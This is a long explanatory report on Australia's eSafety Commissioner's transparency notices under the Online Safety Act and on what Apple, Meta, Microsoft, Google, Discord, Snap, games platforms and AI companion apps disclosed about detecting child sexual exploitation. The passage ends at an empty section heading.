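# Julie Inman Grant's transparency notices to technology and AI companies under Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations

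## What the Expectations ask and what a transparency notice compels

The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) is Australia's national regulator for online safety. It takes complaints about cyberbullying and intimate images and orders services to remove material. It can also make technology companies report on what they do to keep their users safe. Since 2022, eSafety has demanded such reports from Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Google, X, Discord and Snap, and it publishes summaries of their answers. Most of the questions concern child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), eSafety's term for material that sexualises, exploits or abuses children, including AI-generated material, and for activity such as grooming. In November 2026 Parliament passed a digital duty of care, a legal duty to provide a safe online environment, which is set to replace the reporting scheme.

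Julie Inman Grant has led the office for about ten years. She previously worked at Adobe, Microsoft and Twitter (now X), and the last two have since had to answer her notices. McConvey (2026), in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, described her in October as the outgoing Commissioner. In a statement marking her ten years, which Telecompaper covered in *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work. Her office makes a similar case for the notices in its *Key Issues Brief* (2026), in talking points that staff wrote for parliamentary budget hearings. It argues that without information from the industry, the regulator cannot do its job and nobody can hold the companies to account. Explaining the risk on games platforms to a television interviewer,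 she said a predator is "going to go to the digital playgrounds where children are" (The Queenslander, *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards*, 2026).

### The Expectations

The scheme is based on Part 4 of the Online Safety Act 2021 (Australian Government, 2021). Section 45 allows the communications minister to set "basic online safety expectations" by legislative instrument, a rule made under an Act. These expectations can apply to three groups of services: social media; "relevant electronic services", such as messaging, email, dating and online games; and "designated internet services", such as websites, file storage and some generative AI services.

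Section 46 sets the minimum expectations that the minister must include. A provider is expected to take reasonable steps to ensure that people can use its service safely, and to consult the Commissioner about what those steps are. It should also take reasonable steps to minimise cyberbullying of Australian children, abuse of Australian adults, intimate images shared without consent, abhorrent violent material, and "class 1" material, which includes child abuse material and the advocacy of terrorism. It should keep children away from "class 2" material, such as pornography, and give users a clear way to complain.

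The minister can add to this list, and did so in the Australian Government's *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Determination 2022*, which took effect on 24 January 2022. One addition is an expectation that providers will minimise unlawful or harmful material and activity proactively, not only after users report it. Amendments in May 2024 added expectations about generative AI and recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what a service shows to a user.

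Much depends on the phrase "reasonable steps", which neither the Act nor the Determination defines. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) treats it as an objective test of what a properly informed, reasonable person would do in the circumstances. The answer can change with the seriousness of the harm and current industry practice. The Determination gives examples, such as risk assessments, staff training and the most restrictive privacy settings by default on children's services, but a provider may choose other steps if it can justify them. This flexibility makes sense for rules that apply both to Meta and to a small discussion forum, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company meets an Expectation without knowing a good deal about how its service works.

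No court can order a company to meet an expectation, because under section 45(4) the minister's determination "does not impose a duty that is enforceable by proceedings in a court".

### What the Commissioner can demand

The Commissioner can, however, require a provider to report on how far it complied with some or all of the Expectations. A non-periodic notice under section 56 requires one report covering a past period of between six and 24 months. A periodic notice under section 49 requires reports at regular intervals, again of between six and 24 months. The Act's term for both is "reporting notice", but eSafety usually calls them transparency notices. The provider has at least 28 days to answer, counting from the day of a non-periodic notice or from the end of each interval under a periodic one.

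Section 57 requires a company to answer a non-periodic notice, and section 50 requires it to answer a periodic one. Both are civil penalty provisions, so a breach can lead to a fine but is not a crime. The maximum is 500 penalty units, which a court can multiply by five for a company. The government adjusts the value of a penalty unit from time to time. In April 2026 eSafety put the maximum for a company at A$825,000 per contravention, which works out at A$330 a unit.

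Both sections require a provider to comply only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". A company that does not collect a figure and has no means of obtaining it does not break the law by leaving it out, though eSafety expects the company to propose other relevant data and to check first that the substitute is acceptable. A provider cannot refuse to answer on the grounds of commercial secrecy. Under section 63, it also cannot refuse because an answer might incriminate the person who gives it. Individuals, but not companies, get some protection against later use of what they report.

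If a provider fails to answer properly, the Commissioner can issue a formal warning, publish a statement about the failure, issue an infringement notice (a fine without a court hearing) or go to court for a penalty or an injunction. The provider can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision to give it a notice. The Act also allows the Commissioner to impose reporting on a whole class of services through a "reporting determination".

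Section 20 of the Determination provides a weaker tool, the information request. eSafety can ask a provider how many complaints it received about breaches of its terms of use, how quickly it complied with removal notices, what safety measures it has and how well they work, and how many active users it has in Australia. The provider has 30 days to reply. Replying is itself only one of the Expectations, so a provider that ignores the request faces a critical public statement but no fine. eSafety used these requests in late 2024 to ask seven providers how they check users' ages, and more recently to get monthly user numbers from games companies.

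### Failing an Expectation and failing to report

Under this scheme, a company can be fined for failing to answer a question in a transparency notice, but not for lacking the safeguard the question is about. Suppose a messaging company must say, in response to a notice, whether it scans images for known child abuse material. If it truthfully answers that it scans nothing and answers the follow-up questions about its reasons, it has complied and owes no penalty. A rival with excellent scanning risks a fine of up to $825,000 if it leaves the same question blank when it could have answered.

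The first company still faces some consequences. Under section 48 the Commissioner can publish a statement that it has contravened an Expectation, and one failure is enough. (A statement that a company complies requires it to have met all the relevant Expectations at all times during the period.) Even without a statement of contravention, the published summary will show that the company does not scan. The government intended the scheme to work this way, and the official memorandum to the Act, which eSafety quotes in its guidance, refers to "imposing reputational costs". Staff prepared a similar reply in case a senator asked at the hearings why eSafety had not punished companies that fell short. The eSafety brief describes the Expectations as "about transparency rather than enforcement".

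Enforcement comes mainly from mandatory codes and standards, a separate set of rules under the same Act. Industry associations write the codes, and the Commissioner writes the standards. If a company breaches a standard, eSafety can go straight to penalty proceedings. If it breaches a code, eSafety first directs it to comply and can seek a penalty if it does not. The maximum penalty is $49.5 million, 60 times the maximum for failing to report.

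The codes and standards, however, are narrower than the Expectations, so a company can meet every code and still fall short of an Expectation. They cover categories of class 1 and class 2 material, while the Expectations also cover harmful activity and some legal material. In sexual extortion, for example, an offender threatens to share someone's intimate images unless the victim pays, sends more images or meets some other demand. The standards on unlawful material require services to disrupt and deter this abuse when the victim is a child. Those obligations do not apply when the victim is an adult, but the Expectations do, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*.

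eSafety may also use what a company reports under a notice to assess whether the company obeys a code or standard. So the truthful "no" in the example carries no penalty under the reporting scheme, but it could help start a case under another part of the Act.

eSafety used both approaches with Roblox, the games platform, in 2026. In April, it gave Roblox a transparency notice, which required it to explain how it deals with grooming, extremist recruitment, cyberbullying and hate. In August, eSafety secured a court-enforceable undertaking that requires Roblox to change its safeguards, with audits by a third party. Among other things, Roblox agreed to make children's accounts private by default and to stop adults from contacting children they do not know without a parent's consent.

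### One notice from start to finish

The notice to Twitter has the best public record because the dispute over the company's answers ended in the Federal Court. Justice Wheelahan (2026) set out the sequence of events in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*.

Before the Commissioner gives a provider a notice, the Act requires her to consider how many complaints she has received about the service in the past 12 months, whether its safety practices or terms of use are deficient, whether the provider has broken the reporting rules before, and whether it already reports regularly to the government department. She can also consider anything else she thinks relevant. eSafety also looks at how many people, and how many children, use the service, whether it has riskier features such as livestreaming, and how little the provider publishes about its own safety work. It generally sends non-periodic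 notices to about four providers at a time, because a larger group would delay the report. It does not normally accept the same information voluntarily, because it could not then enforce the request.

Twitter's notice, which concerned CSEA, came on 22 February 2023 and set a deadline of 29 March, five weeks later. The reporting period ran from 24 January 2022, the day the Expectations took effect, to 31 January 2023. A schedule to the notice contained 31 questions. Most began with a part that called for a yes, a no or a number, followed by parts that called for an explanation. The Act requires a report "in the manner and form specified", so a company must answer yes or no to a yes/no question, and must list every tool it uses if the question asks for all of them.

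The company, by then part of X Corp, reported on the last day. On 6 April eSafety wrote back, listing questions the company had not answered and answers that lacked details the notice required. X Corp sent a supplementary response on 5 May, but this did not cure the original failure, which became the subject of the penalty case.

Before publishing anything, eSafety asks each recipient to mark what should stay confidential and to give reasons, for instance that it is a trade secret or would help offenders. eSafety weighs those claims and writes a summary of what it considers fit to publish. The public does not see the full response. There is a case for withholding it. When X Corp asked the court to keep its answers closed to inspection, Wheelahan agreed because they described its detection systems in enough detail that offenders might learn to get round them. But outside researchers cannot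 check eSafety's summary against the original.

### Notices and reports so far

By mid-April 2026 eSafety had given 27 non-periodic notices and eight periodic notices, made 11 information requests and published eight transparency reports. A week later, its web page *Basic Online Safety Expectations* listed the same numbers of notices but only seven information requests; the requests to games companies may account for the difference. eSafety has since published two more reports, one in July on the periodic notices and one in October on the games notices, bringing the total to at least ten.

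The eight periodic notices went to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp on 22 July 2024. They required a report every six months for two years, so each company had to answer the same questions up to four times. Skype dropped out when it closed in May 2025. Together, the notices and requests have covered child exploitation, online hate, terrorist material, children's ages, AI companions (chatbots for friendship, emotional support or romance) and games.

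### How services look for abuse

Many of the questions about CSEA concern a few detection methods. The simplest is hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an image or video and compares it with a database of hashes of confirmed abuse material. This finds only "known" material. To find "new" material, which has no hash in any database, a service needs software that estimates from the content itself whether a file shows abuse. A new image may be the first sign of a child victim whom the police have not yet identified.

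Grooming and sexual extortion often take place in text, where there may be no image to match. Language analysis software estimates the probability that each message belongs to such an exchange and flags the likely ones for human review. eSafety explains that it suits financial extortion particularly well because those offenders tend to reuse the same phrases and scripts.

End-to-end encryption makes all of this harder because the provider cannot inspect messages in transit; only the sender and recipient can read them. Under section 8 of the Determination, encrypted services are still expected to take reasonable steps to detect and address unlawful or harmful material. eSafety's suggestions include scanning unencrypted parts of the service, watching for suspicious patterns of behaviour, and giving users an easy way to report what they receive.

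## What companies reported about detecting child sexual exploitation

eSafety's first two reports on CSEA came out in December 2022 and October 2023. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, the companies that had to answer for the first were Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and the video-chat site Omegle. Google, Twitter (X), TikTok, Twitch and Discord answered for the second. Some of the answers revealed basic gaps. In 2022 Snap had no tools for finding new abuse material. Microsoft had none either, although it ran nudity detection on some services, which may have caught some of it. In 2023 Discord was updating its hash lists once a year, so it could go on missing an image for months after experts had confirmed it as abuse.

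These answers helped eSafety decide which eight companies should receive periodic notices in July 2024. It reported on their responses in August 2025, February 2026 and July 2026. The July report, which Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* (2026) dates to the 14th, was the third of four planned, and the companies' last answers were due in August 2026. Each report covers about half a year that ended six to eight months before publication, so a company may have changed its practice by the time the report appears.

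### Known material

eSafety's *The first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) found that several large services were not using hash matching, or were using it on only part of the content they carried, even though the tools are widely available and false matches are very rare. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth in 2009, has a reported error rate of about one in 50 billion.

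Microsoft scanned files in OneDrive only when people shared them. In Outlook, it scanned images attached to emails leaving North America, but not those sent from elsewhere. Apple checked images in iCloud email but nothing in iCloud storage, and it did not check videos on any service. Google checked images in Gmail and Google Chat but not videos. Discord checked images and the first frame of GIFs, but not videos.

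Most of these gaps have since narrowed. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* reports that Microsoft extended its scanning to Outlook attachments sent worldwide and to stored OneDrive files, and that Discord started limited video matching. Google developed video matching for Gmail and Chat in the first half of 2025, then switched it on for both, and for its Gemini chatbot, in the second half. eSafety listed no comparable change for Apple in either of its 2026 summaries.

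Hash matching also depends on how complete and current the list of hashes is. Many hashes come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child exploitation in the United States. In the second half of 2024, Meta updated its lists from outside sources at least every hour, while Google imported NCMEC's video hashes only once.

Services can also block links to websites that host known abuse material. Discord joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a list of these links, in 2023. It told eSafety that it joined so it could start blocking them. According to eSafety, Discord began doing so in the second half of 2025. Microsoft started blocking the links on Outlook and Teams in the same period.

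The first periodic report also gave the share of abuse material that each service found with its own tools before any user reported it. The share was close to 100% on OneDrive and Outlook, 99% on Gmail, 96% on Facebook, 67% on Snapchat, 60% on Discord and 31% on WhatsApp. Apple had not tracked the figure.

These figures leave out everything that neither the tools nor the users found, so they are not success rates. OneDrive reached almost 100% even though Microsoft was scanning only shared files, and only for known material. The companies also counted different things, such as deleted messages at Discord and banned accounts at WhatsApp. eSafety points out that a high share of user reports may simply mean that a service has made its reporting options easy to find.

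### New material

Services look for new abuse material with programs called classifiers, which learn its typical features from large sets of examples and flag likely cases. Human reviewers usually check the flags. Thorn, an American child-safety charity, reports 99% precision for its own classifier, meaning that about one flag in a hundred is wrong. Precision does not measure how much abuse material the classifier misses.

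Of the 28 million images that companies and others reported to NCMEC in 2024, 44% were new or unique. Sexual extortion produces more new images because offenders press children into making them.

By late 2024, Snap and Microsoft had improved on their 2022 answers. Snap was running classifiers on the public parts of Snapchat, and Microsoft was running one on Xbox. Meta used classifiers on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Google used them on YouTube. But Microsoft still had none on OneDrive, Outlook or Teams. Google had none on Gmail, Chat, Meet or Messages, and on Google Drive it used them only on accounts already marked as suspicious by other means. Snap applied them to private chats only when a user reported something, and Apple did not use them at all.

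Most companies looked for new abuse where users publish things, but not where they store them or send them privately. Discord, however, also ran its classifiers on direct messages, which suggests that a company can look for new abuse in private messages if it has not encrypted them. The published answers do not show how accurate Discord's tools were.

The answers on this question barely changed from one report to the next. The February 2026 report named almost the same services as the one before it. Google had researched wider use of classifiers in Drive but had not yet extended them. In the July report, Discord had a new tool for videos, and eSafety again listed undetected new material among its main concerns. Inman Grant called the progress up to February "more incremental than monumental" in a statement eSafety released with the second report.

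### Live abuse in video calls

Some offenders watch or direct the abuse of a child over a video call, sometimes for payment. A live call has no finished file to compare with a database, so a service has to analyse the images during the call. Several companies already analysed public broadcasts in a similar way. YouTube combined video classifiers, language analysis and human moderators, and Meta used its own classifiers on Facebook Live and Instagram Live. Yet the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, found in 2023 that live abuse typically takes place in video calls, where offenders can hide it more easily.

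In the first periodic report, no company was using detection tools on its video calls. Skype was the first to start, in February 2025, when it began running an internal program on calls by high-risk users in certain regions, including Australia. If the program detected abuse, it switched off the video. eSafety had been asking Skype for a tool like this since 2022, but it ran for only about three months before the service closed.

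Microsoft introduced a new tool for detecting child sexual exploitation in Teams video calls in the second half of 2025. It was the only company in the July 2026 report using any such tool. WhatsApp, Snapchat, Discord, Google Meet, Facebook Messenger and Apple's FaceTime had none.

In February, before the Teams tool became public, Inman Grant had blamed the lack of progress on "a failure of industry will, not of technical capability". Microsoft's two tools support her claim for calls that a company can inspect. Teams does not encrypt calls end to end by default, and Skype did so only in its Private Conversations feature. The tools are weaker evidence about FaceTime or WhatsApp, where the provider cannot see the call. eSafety's summaries do not include how many calls Microsoft's tools interrupted or how often they did so by mistake.

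### Grooming and sexual extortion

eSafety received 2,206 complaints of sexual extortion in the second half of 2025. Males made 85% of them, and men aged 18 to 24 were the largest group, with 803. Complainants named Instagram most often (695 times), followed by WhatsApp (612) and Telegram (558). These numbers do not show which company protects people best or worst. One complaint can name several services, popular services will naturally come up more often, and many victims never contact eSafety.

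The complaints are more useful for showing how the crime moves between services. Adults most often met the offender on Tinder, and children on TikTok. The threat often came later, on a different service. Children most often received it on Telegram, iMessage or Snapchat, and adults on WhatsApp, Telegram or Instagram. The company that runs the service where they met may therefore see only friendly messages, while the threats arrive in a private chat run by another company. Of these services, TikTok, Telegram and Tinder did not receive periodic notices, although eSafety had sent one-off notices to TikTok and Telegram.

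The table shows where each company used language analysis to look for sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, according to eSafety.

| Company | Language analysis | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | None | Nudity warnings |
| Discord | None | Alerts to teenagers about unfamiliar senders; a model that looks for offending communities |
| Google | YouTube only | User reports |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram and Threads; in private messages, only what users report | Classifiers that look for grooming on Instagram Direct |
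| Microsoft | Xbox only | User reports on Teams |
| Snap | Only what users report | Warnings to teenagers; blocks on certain search terms and usernames |
| WhatsApp | Channels, and messages that users report | Detection of suspicious words outside messages, and of harmful communities |

In 2024 Discord was testing language analysis on direct messages to detect sexual extortion of children. It ended the trial, telling eSafety that the tool's signals were not accurate enough. It now uses a model to find communities that organise extortion. eSafety objects that this will miss an offender who acts alone, such as a former partner, and that Discord has not specifically committed to bringing language analysis back.

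Discord's reason deserves some weight, since a tool that often misreads ordinary teenage conversations would send many of them to human reviewers. But the published summary does not include Discord's error rate, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tool was poor or the company gave up early. Inman Grant has said that her investigators gave several companies offenders' most common scripts and phrases, which should make at least the repetitive financial scams easier to recognise.

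Apple relied on Communication Safety, a feature that detects nudity in pictures and videos on the phone, blurs them and shows a warning. Apple first switched it on by default for users under 13, and by the third report for those under 18. An adult, or a child whose device has the wrong age, has to turn it on. The feature may make a child reconsider opening or sending a nude picture, but it cannot detect a threat. In iMessage, a victim could report only an image or video that the feature had flagged, which might mean sending Apple their own intimate picture. The victim had nothing to report in iMessage if the offender had obtained the picture on another app, or was bluffing and had none.

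Snap warned teenagers aged 13 to 17 when they received messages from certain potentially risky senders, such as people who shared no friends with them or whom other users had blocked or reported. In Australia, 99.64% of the teenagers who received a warning clicked through to the message, and 0.30% chose the option to report or block the sender. The warnings discouraged few teenagers from looking, but it is harder to say whether they did any good. Some of the senders were probably harmless, and the 0.30% does not include teenagers who read the message and then ignored it.

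Meta did the most to detect exploitation in private messages. On Instagram Direct, it began using classifiers built on large language models to look for adults grooming children in Australia, without needing a user report. The system can act automatically or send the conversation to a reviewer. Meta has started to extend this work to sexual extortion.

### The dispute over encryption

End-to-end encryption explains some of the gaps above. Between 2022 and the first periodic report, Google Messages and Facebook Messenger introduced it, and Discord did so for voice and video calls. NCMEC believes that the spread of end-to-end encryption has contributed to a fall in the number of reports it receives.

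eSafety argues that companies can still use the other measures in its guidance, such as scanning whatever they have not encrypted. WhatsApp, for instance, matches hashes on profile and group pictures even though it cannot read messages. And encryption does not explain every gap: Microsoft could read ordinary Teams chats but did not look for extortion there. Inman Grant goes a step further. She told the public in July that "effective third-party on-device technologies" were already on sale, in a statement released by eSafety. Such software can check content on the phone itself, before the phone encrypts it or after it decrypts it.

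Companies that offer encrypted messaging, and the digital rights groups that support them, object most strongly to this last proposal. If software on a phone inspects private messages and reports some of them, people other than the sender and recipient can learn what the messages contain. Critics also fear that a government could later order the same software to look for political material, and that hackers could attack it. Hash matching rarely makes mistakes, but a program that interprets language or unfamiliar images is less reliable, and even a small error rate could expose many innocent conversations when people send billions of messages.

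Apple's nudity warnings avoid much of this problem because they go to the user, not to Apple. This also means that Apple learns nothing about the offender unless the user makes a report.

Section 8 of the Expectations calls for reasonable steps on encrypted services but does not name a technology. Similarly, the enforceable standards require detection technology only where it is appropriate, but providers must still disrupt and deter child exploitation even where technical limits or the risk of a systemic weakness restrict what they can do.

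In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages in May. eSafety has urged Meta to start running its extortion tools on those messages without waiting for reports, since encryption would no longer be an obstacle. The answers due in August 2026 are the first that could show whether Meta did so.

Where a company cannot read messages, it depends heavily on users to report abuse. Several services made reporting difficult. WhatsApp had no specific reporting category for child abuse or sexual extortion, and Discord users could not make a report from within a video call. Google recently added a reporting form to Google Messages, but eSafety found it long and complicated. In the second half of 2025, Google received no reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse through Messages worldwide.

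Response times varied just as widely. In late 2024 moderators at Threads took a median of 33 minutes to respond to a report of CSEA, while those at WhatsApp took about 27 hours. Snap cut its median from 90 minutes to 11 between the first and second reports, and the time that abuse material stayed available on Snapchat fell from three hours and 21 minutes to 18 minutes.

### Games

In April 2026 eSafety sent one-off notices to the providers of the gaming services Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam. The notices covered the year to 20 March 2026. Children often meet strangers on these services, and offenders may then move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.

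eSafety was already dealing with Roblox under the codes and standards. In September 2025 the company had made nine safety commitments, which included making accounts private by default for users under 16 and preventing adults from contacting them without a parent's consent, according to eSafety's *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*. When eSafety tested the platform in early 2026, it found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Anyone on Roblox could also see a child's profile and list of connections.

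These tests led to the undertaking of August 2026, in which Roblox promised both safeguards again. Roblox had three months to make the changes, and eSafety can ask the Federal Court to enforce them. The undertaking also required third-party audits, which no one had done before under the Online Safety Act. Roblox maintains that it was already meeting its legal obligations.

The report on all four games services followed on 2 October. The Queenslander reported that Fortnite and Minecraft had protections for children's accounts but relied on users to give their own age. A child who claimed to be an adult could therefore reach high-risk features, such as all-ages chatrooms or, in Minecraft, unmoderated outside servers. Valve, which runs Steam, used no detection tools on Steam Chat, according to RYT9's *ออสเตรเลียจี้ Roblox-Fortnite-Minecraft ยกระดับคุ้มครองเด็ก*, a Thai news report on the findings.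 Where Valve and Roblox did use language detection, they trained it only on their own data and did not retrain it regularly. That could be a weakness, because offenders change their wording and operate on other services. Valve took no part in industry programs against child exploitation, whereas Roblox and Minecraft's developer, Mojang, had joined several.

Roblox replied that it had "invested heavily" in one of the largest safety teams in gaming. It also cited its mandatory age checks for chat, which it said no other large platform had adopted on the same scale. Those checks began in Australia on 3 December 2025, so they applied only to the last three and a half months of the period the notice covered.

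## Generative AI and recommender systems in the Expectations and the notices

Most of the abuse described so far passes between users, but a generative AI service can produce abusive material itself. Recommender systems can bring harmful material, or an offender's account, to people who never searched for it. The Expectations did not mention either technology until 2024.

### The 2024 amendment

The Minister for Communications added section 8A to the Expectations through the *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Amendment Determination 2024*, which took effect on 31 May 2024. The section applies to any provider that uses generative AI on its service or enables others to use it there. The provider should take reasonable steps to build safety into the AI when designing, introducing and maintaining it. The provider should also proactively minimise the use of the AI to produce unlawful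 or harmful material, or to help with unlawful or harmful activity.

The section's examples of reasonable steps are assessing and reducing risks at every stage, including after release, and explaining the AI and its risks to users. Others are, as far as reasonably practicable, keeping unlawful and harmful material out of the training data and detecting and blocking prompts that would generate such material. None of the examples specifically concerns checking the AI's output, but a provider that never did so would struggle to show that it had minimised harmful material.

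One company may train an AI model, another may adapt it, and a third may put it in an app. According to the Minister for Communications' *Explanatory Statement* (2024), section 8A applies to every covered service in this chain, but what counts as reasonable depends on what each service controls.

Section 8B has the same structure. A provider should design its recommender systems with safety in mind and minimise how much they amplify unlawful or harmful material. It could, for example, let users complain about what the system shows them, or let them turn recommendations off where this is technically feasible. The Minister for Communications defines recommender systems to include those that suggest people to follow. This matters for grooming because a system that suggests children's accounts to adult strangers can help an offender without showing anyone an unlawful image.

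The amendment also added section 6(2A), under which providers should take reasonable steps to make the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in designing and running any service that children are likely to use. The phrase comes from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. The expectation applies to a chatbot that children are likely to use, even if the company built it for adults and its terms of use say "adults only".

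The government regarded AI and recommender systems as already within the scheme before 2024. The Minister for Communications presents the new sections as a response to growing risks, which helps explain why eSafety was already asking about both technologies. A draft included an expectation that services publish their own regular transparency reports. After companies objected during consultation, the government listed this only as an example of a reasonable step in the final version.

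### What eSafety asked about recommender systems in 2023

In the CSEA notices of February 2023, eSafety asked Google, Twitter, TikTok, Twitch and Discord what goals they had set for their recommender systems and which signals the systems relied on most. eSafety cited Stanford Internet Observatory research showing that a user who followed one account selling sexual images of minors received suggestions for other sellers.

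Twitter said its goal was to increase the time people spent on the platform. Its system favoured posts that users were likely to engage with and unlikely to report. TikTok said its For You feed aimed for personal interest, variety and safety. Google said YouTube helped people find videos they would value, and that it used classifiers and other measures to reduce the chance of showing them problematic ones. Discord said it had no recommender system for its directory of public servers, which it sorted by number of users.

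The signals were mostly ordinary measures of attention, such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. TikTok, for instance, gave more weight to whether a user finished a long video than to whether the user lived in the same country as its creator.

These answers describe what the companies wanted their systems to do. eSafety's comparison of them has no figures for how often a system recommended abuse material or suggested a child's account to an adult, so it cannot show which service was safer. In response to a separate notice about online hate, X reported that, as of May 2023, it had not tested Twitter's recommender systems to reduce the risk of them amplifying hateful conduct, according to eSafety (2024).

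### Why AI-generated abuse material is hard to detect

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* explains that the definition of CSEA in Australian law covers AI-generated material, including text, images and video.

Finding the image is harder because a newly generated picture has no hash to match. Services can block further copies once experts have confirmed the image and added its hash, but by then the same user may have generated hundreds of different ones. NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, about 14 times as many as the year before.

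Text needs other checks, because software has to judge what a chatbot conversation means from its context. A list of banned words is the cheapest check, but it misses coded language and may block a child who is asking for help.

Companies can try to stop AI-generated abuse at four points:

- **Training data.** A developer can remove abuse material before it trains a model. This may not be enough, because a model that has learned from harmless pictures of children and from adult pornography may still be able to combine the two.
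- **User prompts.** A service can refuse a request before the model answers it. Users can try to get round this by rewording the request.
- **Model outputs.** A service can check each answer before the user sees it. This can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt, but the service has to check everything the model produces.
- **Sharing.** The user may post the result on another company's service, which sees only a new image and knows nothing about the prompt behind it.

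Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can avoid the checks on prompts and outputs, which leaves only the choice of training data and the checks on sharing as safeguards.

### What Google disclosed about Gemini

The periodic notices also covered AI-generated abuse, according to the Albany Advertiser. Gemini was the only AI chatbot mentioned in eSafety's list of improvements for the second half of 2025. The video matching that Google turned on for Gemini can detect known abuse videos that users upload, but not videos that a model has just generated.

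Google had already given some figures about Gemini in response to a notice about terrorist and violent extremist material, which eSafety sent in March 2024 and published the results of a year later. According to eSafety, Google received 86 user reports of suspected AI-generated CSEA made with Gemini between 1 April 2023 and 29 February 2024. Google also received 258 reports that eSafety at first described as about suspected AI-generated terrorist and extremist material.

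That description of the 258 reports was wrong. In May 2025 Google pointed out that it had reviewed them under Gemini's "Dangerous Content" policies, which cover terrorism and other subjects. eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) corrected the error in July, four months after the original report, but the first version had already spread. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, describes all 258 as complaints about "deepfake terrorism content".

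Google could not say how many reports in either group it had confirmed. Even a confirmed count would not show how often Gemini produced abuse material, because people who want such material have no reason to report it. It also would not show how many attempts Gemini refused. The 86 reports show little more than that some users thought they had seen AI-generated abuse.

### The notices to AI companion companies

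On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent notices to four companies whose AI companions were among the most popular with Australian children: Character Technologies (Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (Nomi), Chai Research (Chai) and Chub AI. The notices covered 1 July to 30 September 2025. eSafety cited an estimate that Character.AI had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia.

The questions covered CSEA, pornography (including sexually explicit chats with children), and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. eSafety asked how the companies checked ages, enforced their terms of use and staffed their safety work. It also asked which AI models they used, what data had gone into the models, how they tested them, and how they checked prompts and outputs.

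eSafety published the findings in March 2026. None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on users to state their own age when they signed up, or on age ratings in app stores, and Apple's store enforced its ratings only if a parent had switched on parental controls. Character.AI did have a separate version for under-18s with stricter filters, but a child who gave a false age could get round it. When Chai discovered that a user was below its minimum age, it took no action. The other three companies banned or suspended such users.

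The table shows what the companies reported about checks for new CSEA, testing and staff. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

| Service | Prompt checks | Output checks | Red-teaming | Trust and safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | All models | All relevant models | All models in use | 37 |
| Chai | 33% of models; none on 22% | All relevant models that it hosted itself | All models in use | 6.5 |
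| Chub AI | Keyword list on 56% of models | None | Some models | None |
| Nomi | 67% of models | 50% of models | Some models | None dedicated, out of 7 staff |

Chai's prompt figures do not add up to 100% because eSafety did not expect checks on some of the company's models, and an outside partner hosted another. Chai said the partner checked prompts but not outputs. To limit adult content in outputs, Chub AI chose models that it thought were less likely to produce it, but had no way of checking whether they did.

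The percentages are shares of models, not conversations, and a service may send most of its chats through a single model. At Nomi, for example, half the models, including the company's proprietary one, had no prompt checks for self-harm or pornography. The figures also do not show how well the checks worked. eSafety asked for error rates, but Chub AI had none, Nomi no longer recorded them or did not know them, and Chai rated its tools only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured performance in other ways.

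The companies also varied in how closely they checked training data. Character.AI and Chai used classifiers and language analysis to look for harmful material in the training data for their own text models. Chub AI relied entirely on models that members of online communities had adapted and shared, so other people had chosen most of the data. Every company except Chub AI also used its users' conversations to refine its models. This could make the chatbots more engaging, but a model may learn from sexual or suicidal conversations unless the company filters them out first.

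### Responses to abuse and self-harm

Chub AI had some of the weakest filters but one of the firmest responses to abuse images. It said it removed any such image it detected in a prompt, reported it to an enforcement authority, warned the user that this was a crime and deleted the account. Neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported CSEA to NCMEC or any authority. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate CSEA, which eSafety considered inadequate for unlawful material. Character.AI reported known material in prompts to NCMEC, but not new material.

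eSafety also found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a prompt. Chai's own account is hard to square with this. It said that it passed such messages to a different model, which offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety published both statements without explaining the difference.

None of the four used sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a message expresses positive or negative feelings. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it tried to identify the user's intention instead. Chai's objection is reasonable, since a sad scene in a story does not mean its author is in danger. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress without a separate tool, but it had no current error rates to support this.

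### Why the report counts do not rank the services

The companies also had to say how many reports of CSEA they had received worldwide and confirmed as breaches of their terms of use. Character.AI had 1,527, Chub AI 47, Chai 8 and Nomi 2. Character.AI also had the most safety staff and the most complete checks, so these counts may not show which service is the most dangerous.

Character.AI's larger size partly explains why it had more confirmed reports than Chai. In an eSafety survey, 5% of Australian children had used Character.AI and 1% had used Chai. But Character.AI had about 190 times as many confirmed reports, so size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Character.AI may also have had more abuse or more people looking for it, but the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

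Report numbers also depend on the companies' own rules. Nomi's terms banned unlawful material but did not specifically ban generating CSEA. Chub AI said that all 47 of its reports concerned drawings and came from "trusted flaggers" (people or organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content) rather than ordinary users. In 2023 eSafety warned that a high number of reports may mean a company takes abuse seriously, and that it was more worried by low numbers from widely used services.

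### How many children use AI companions

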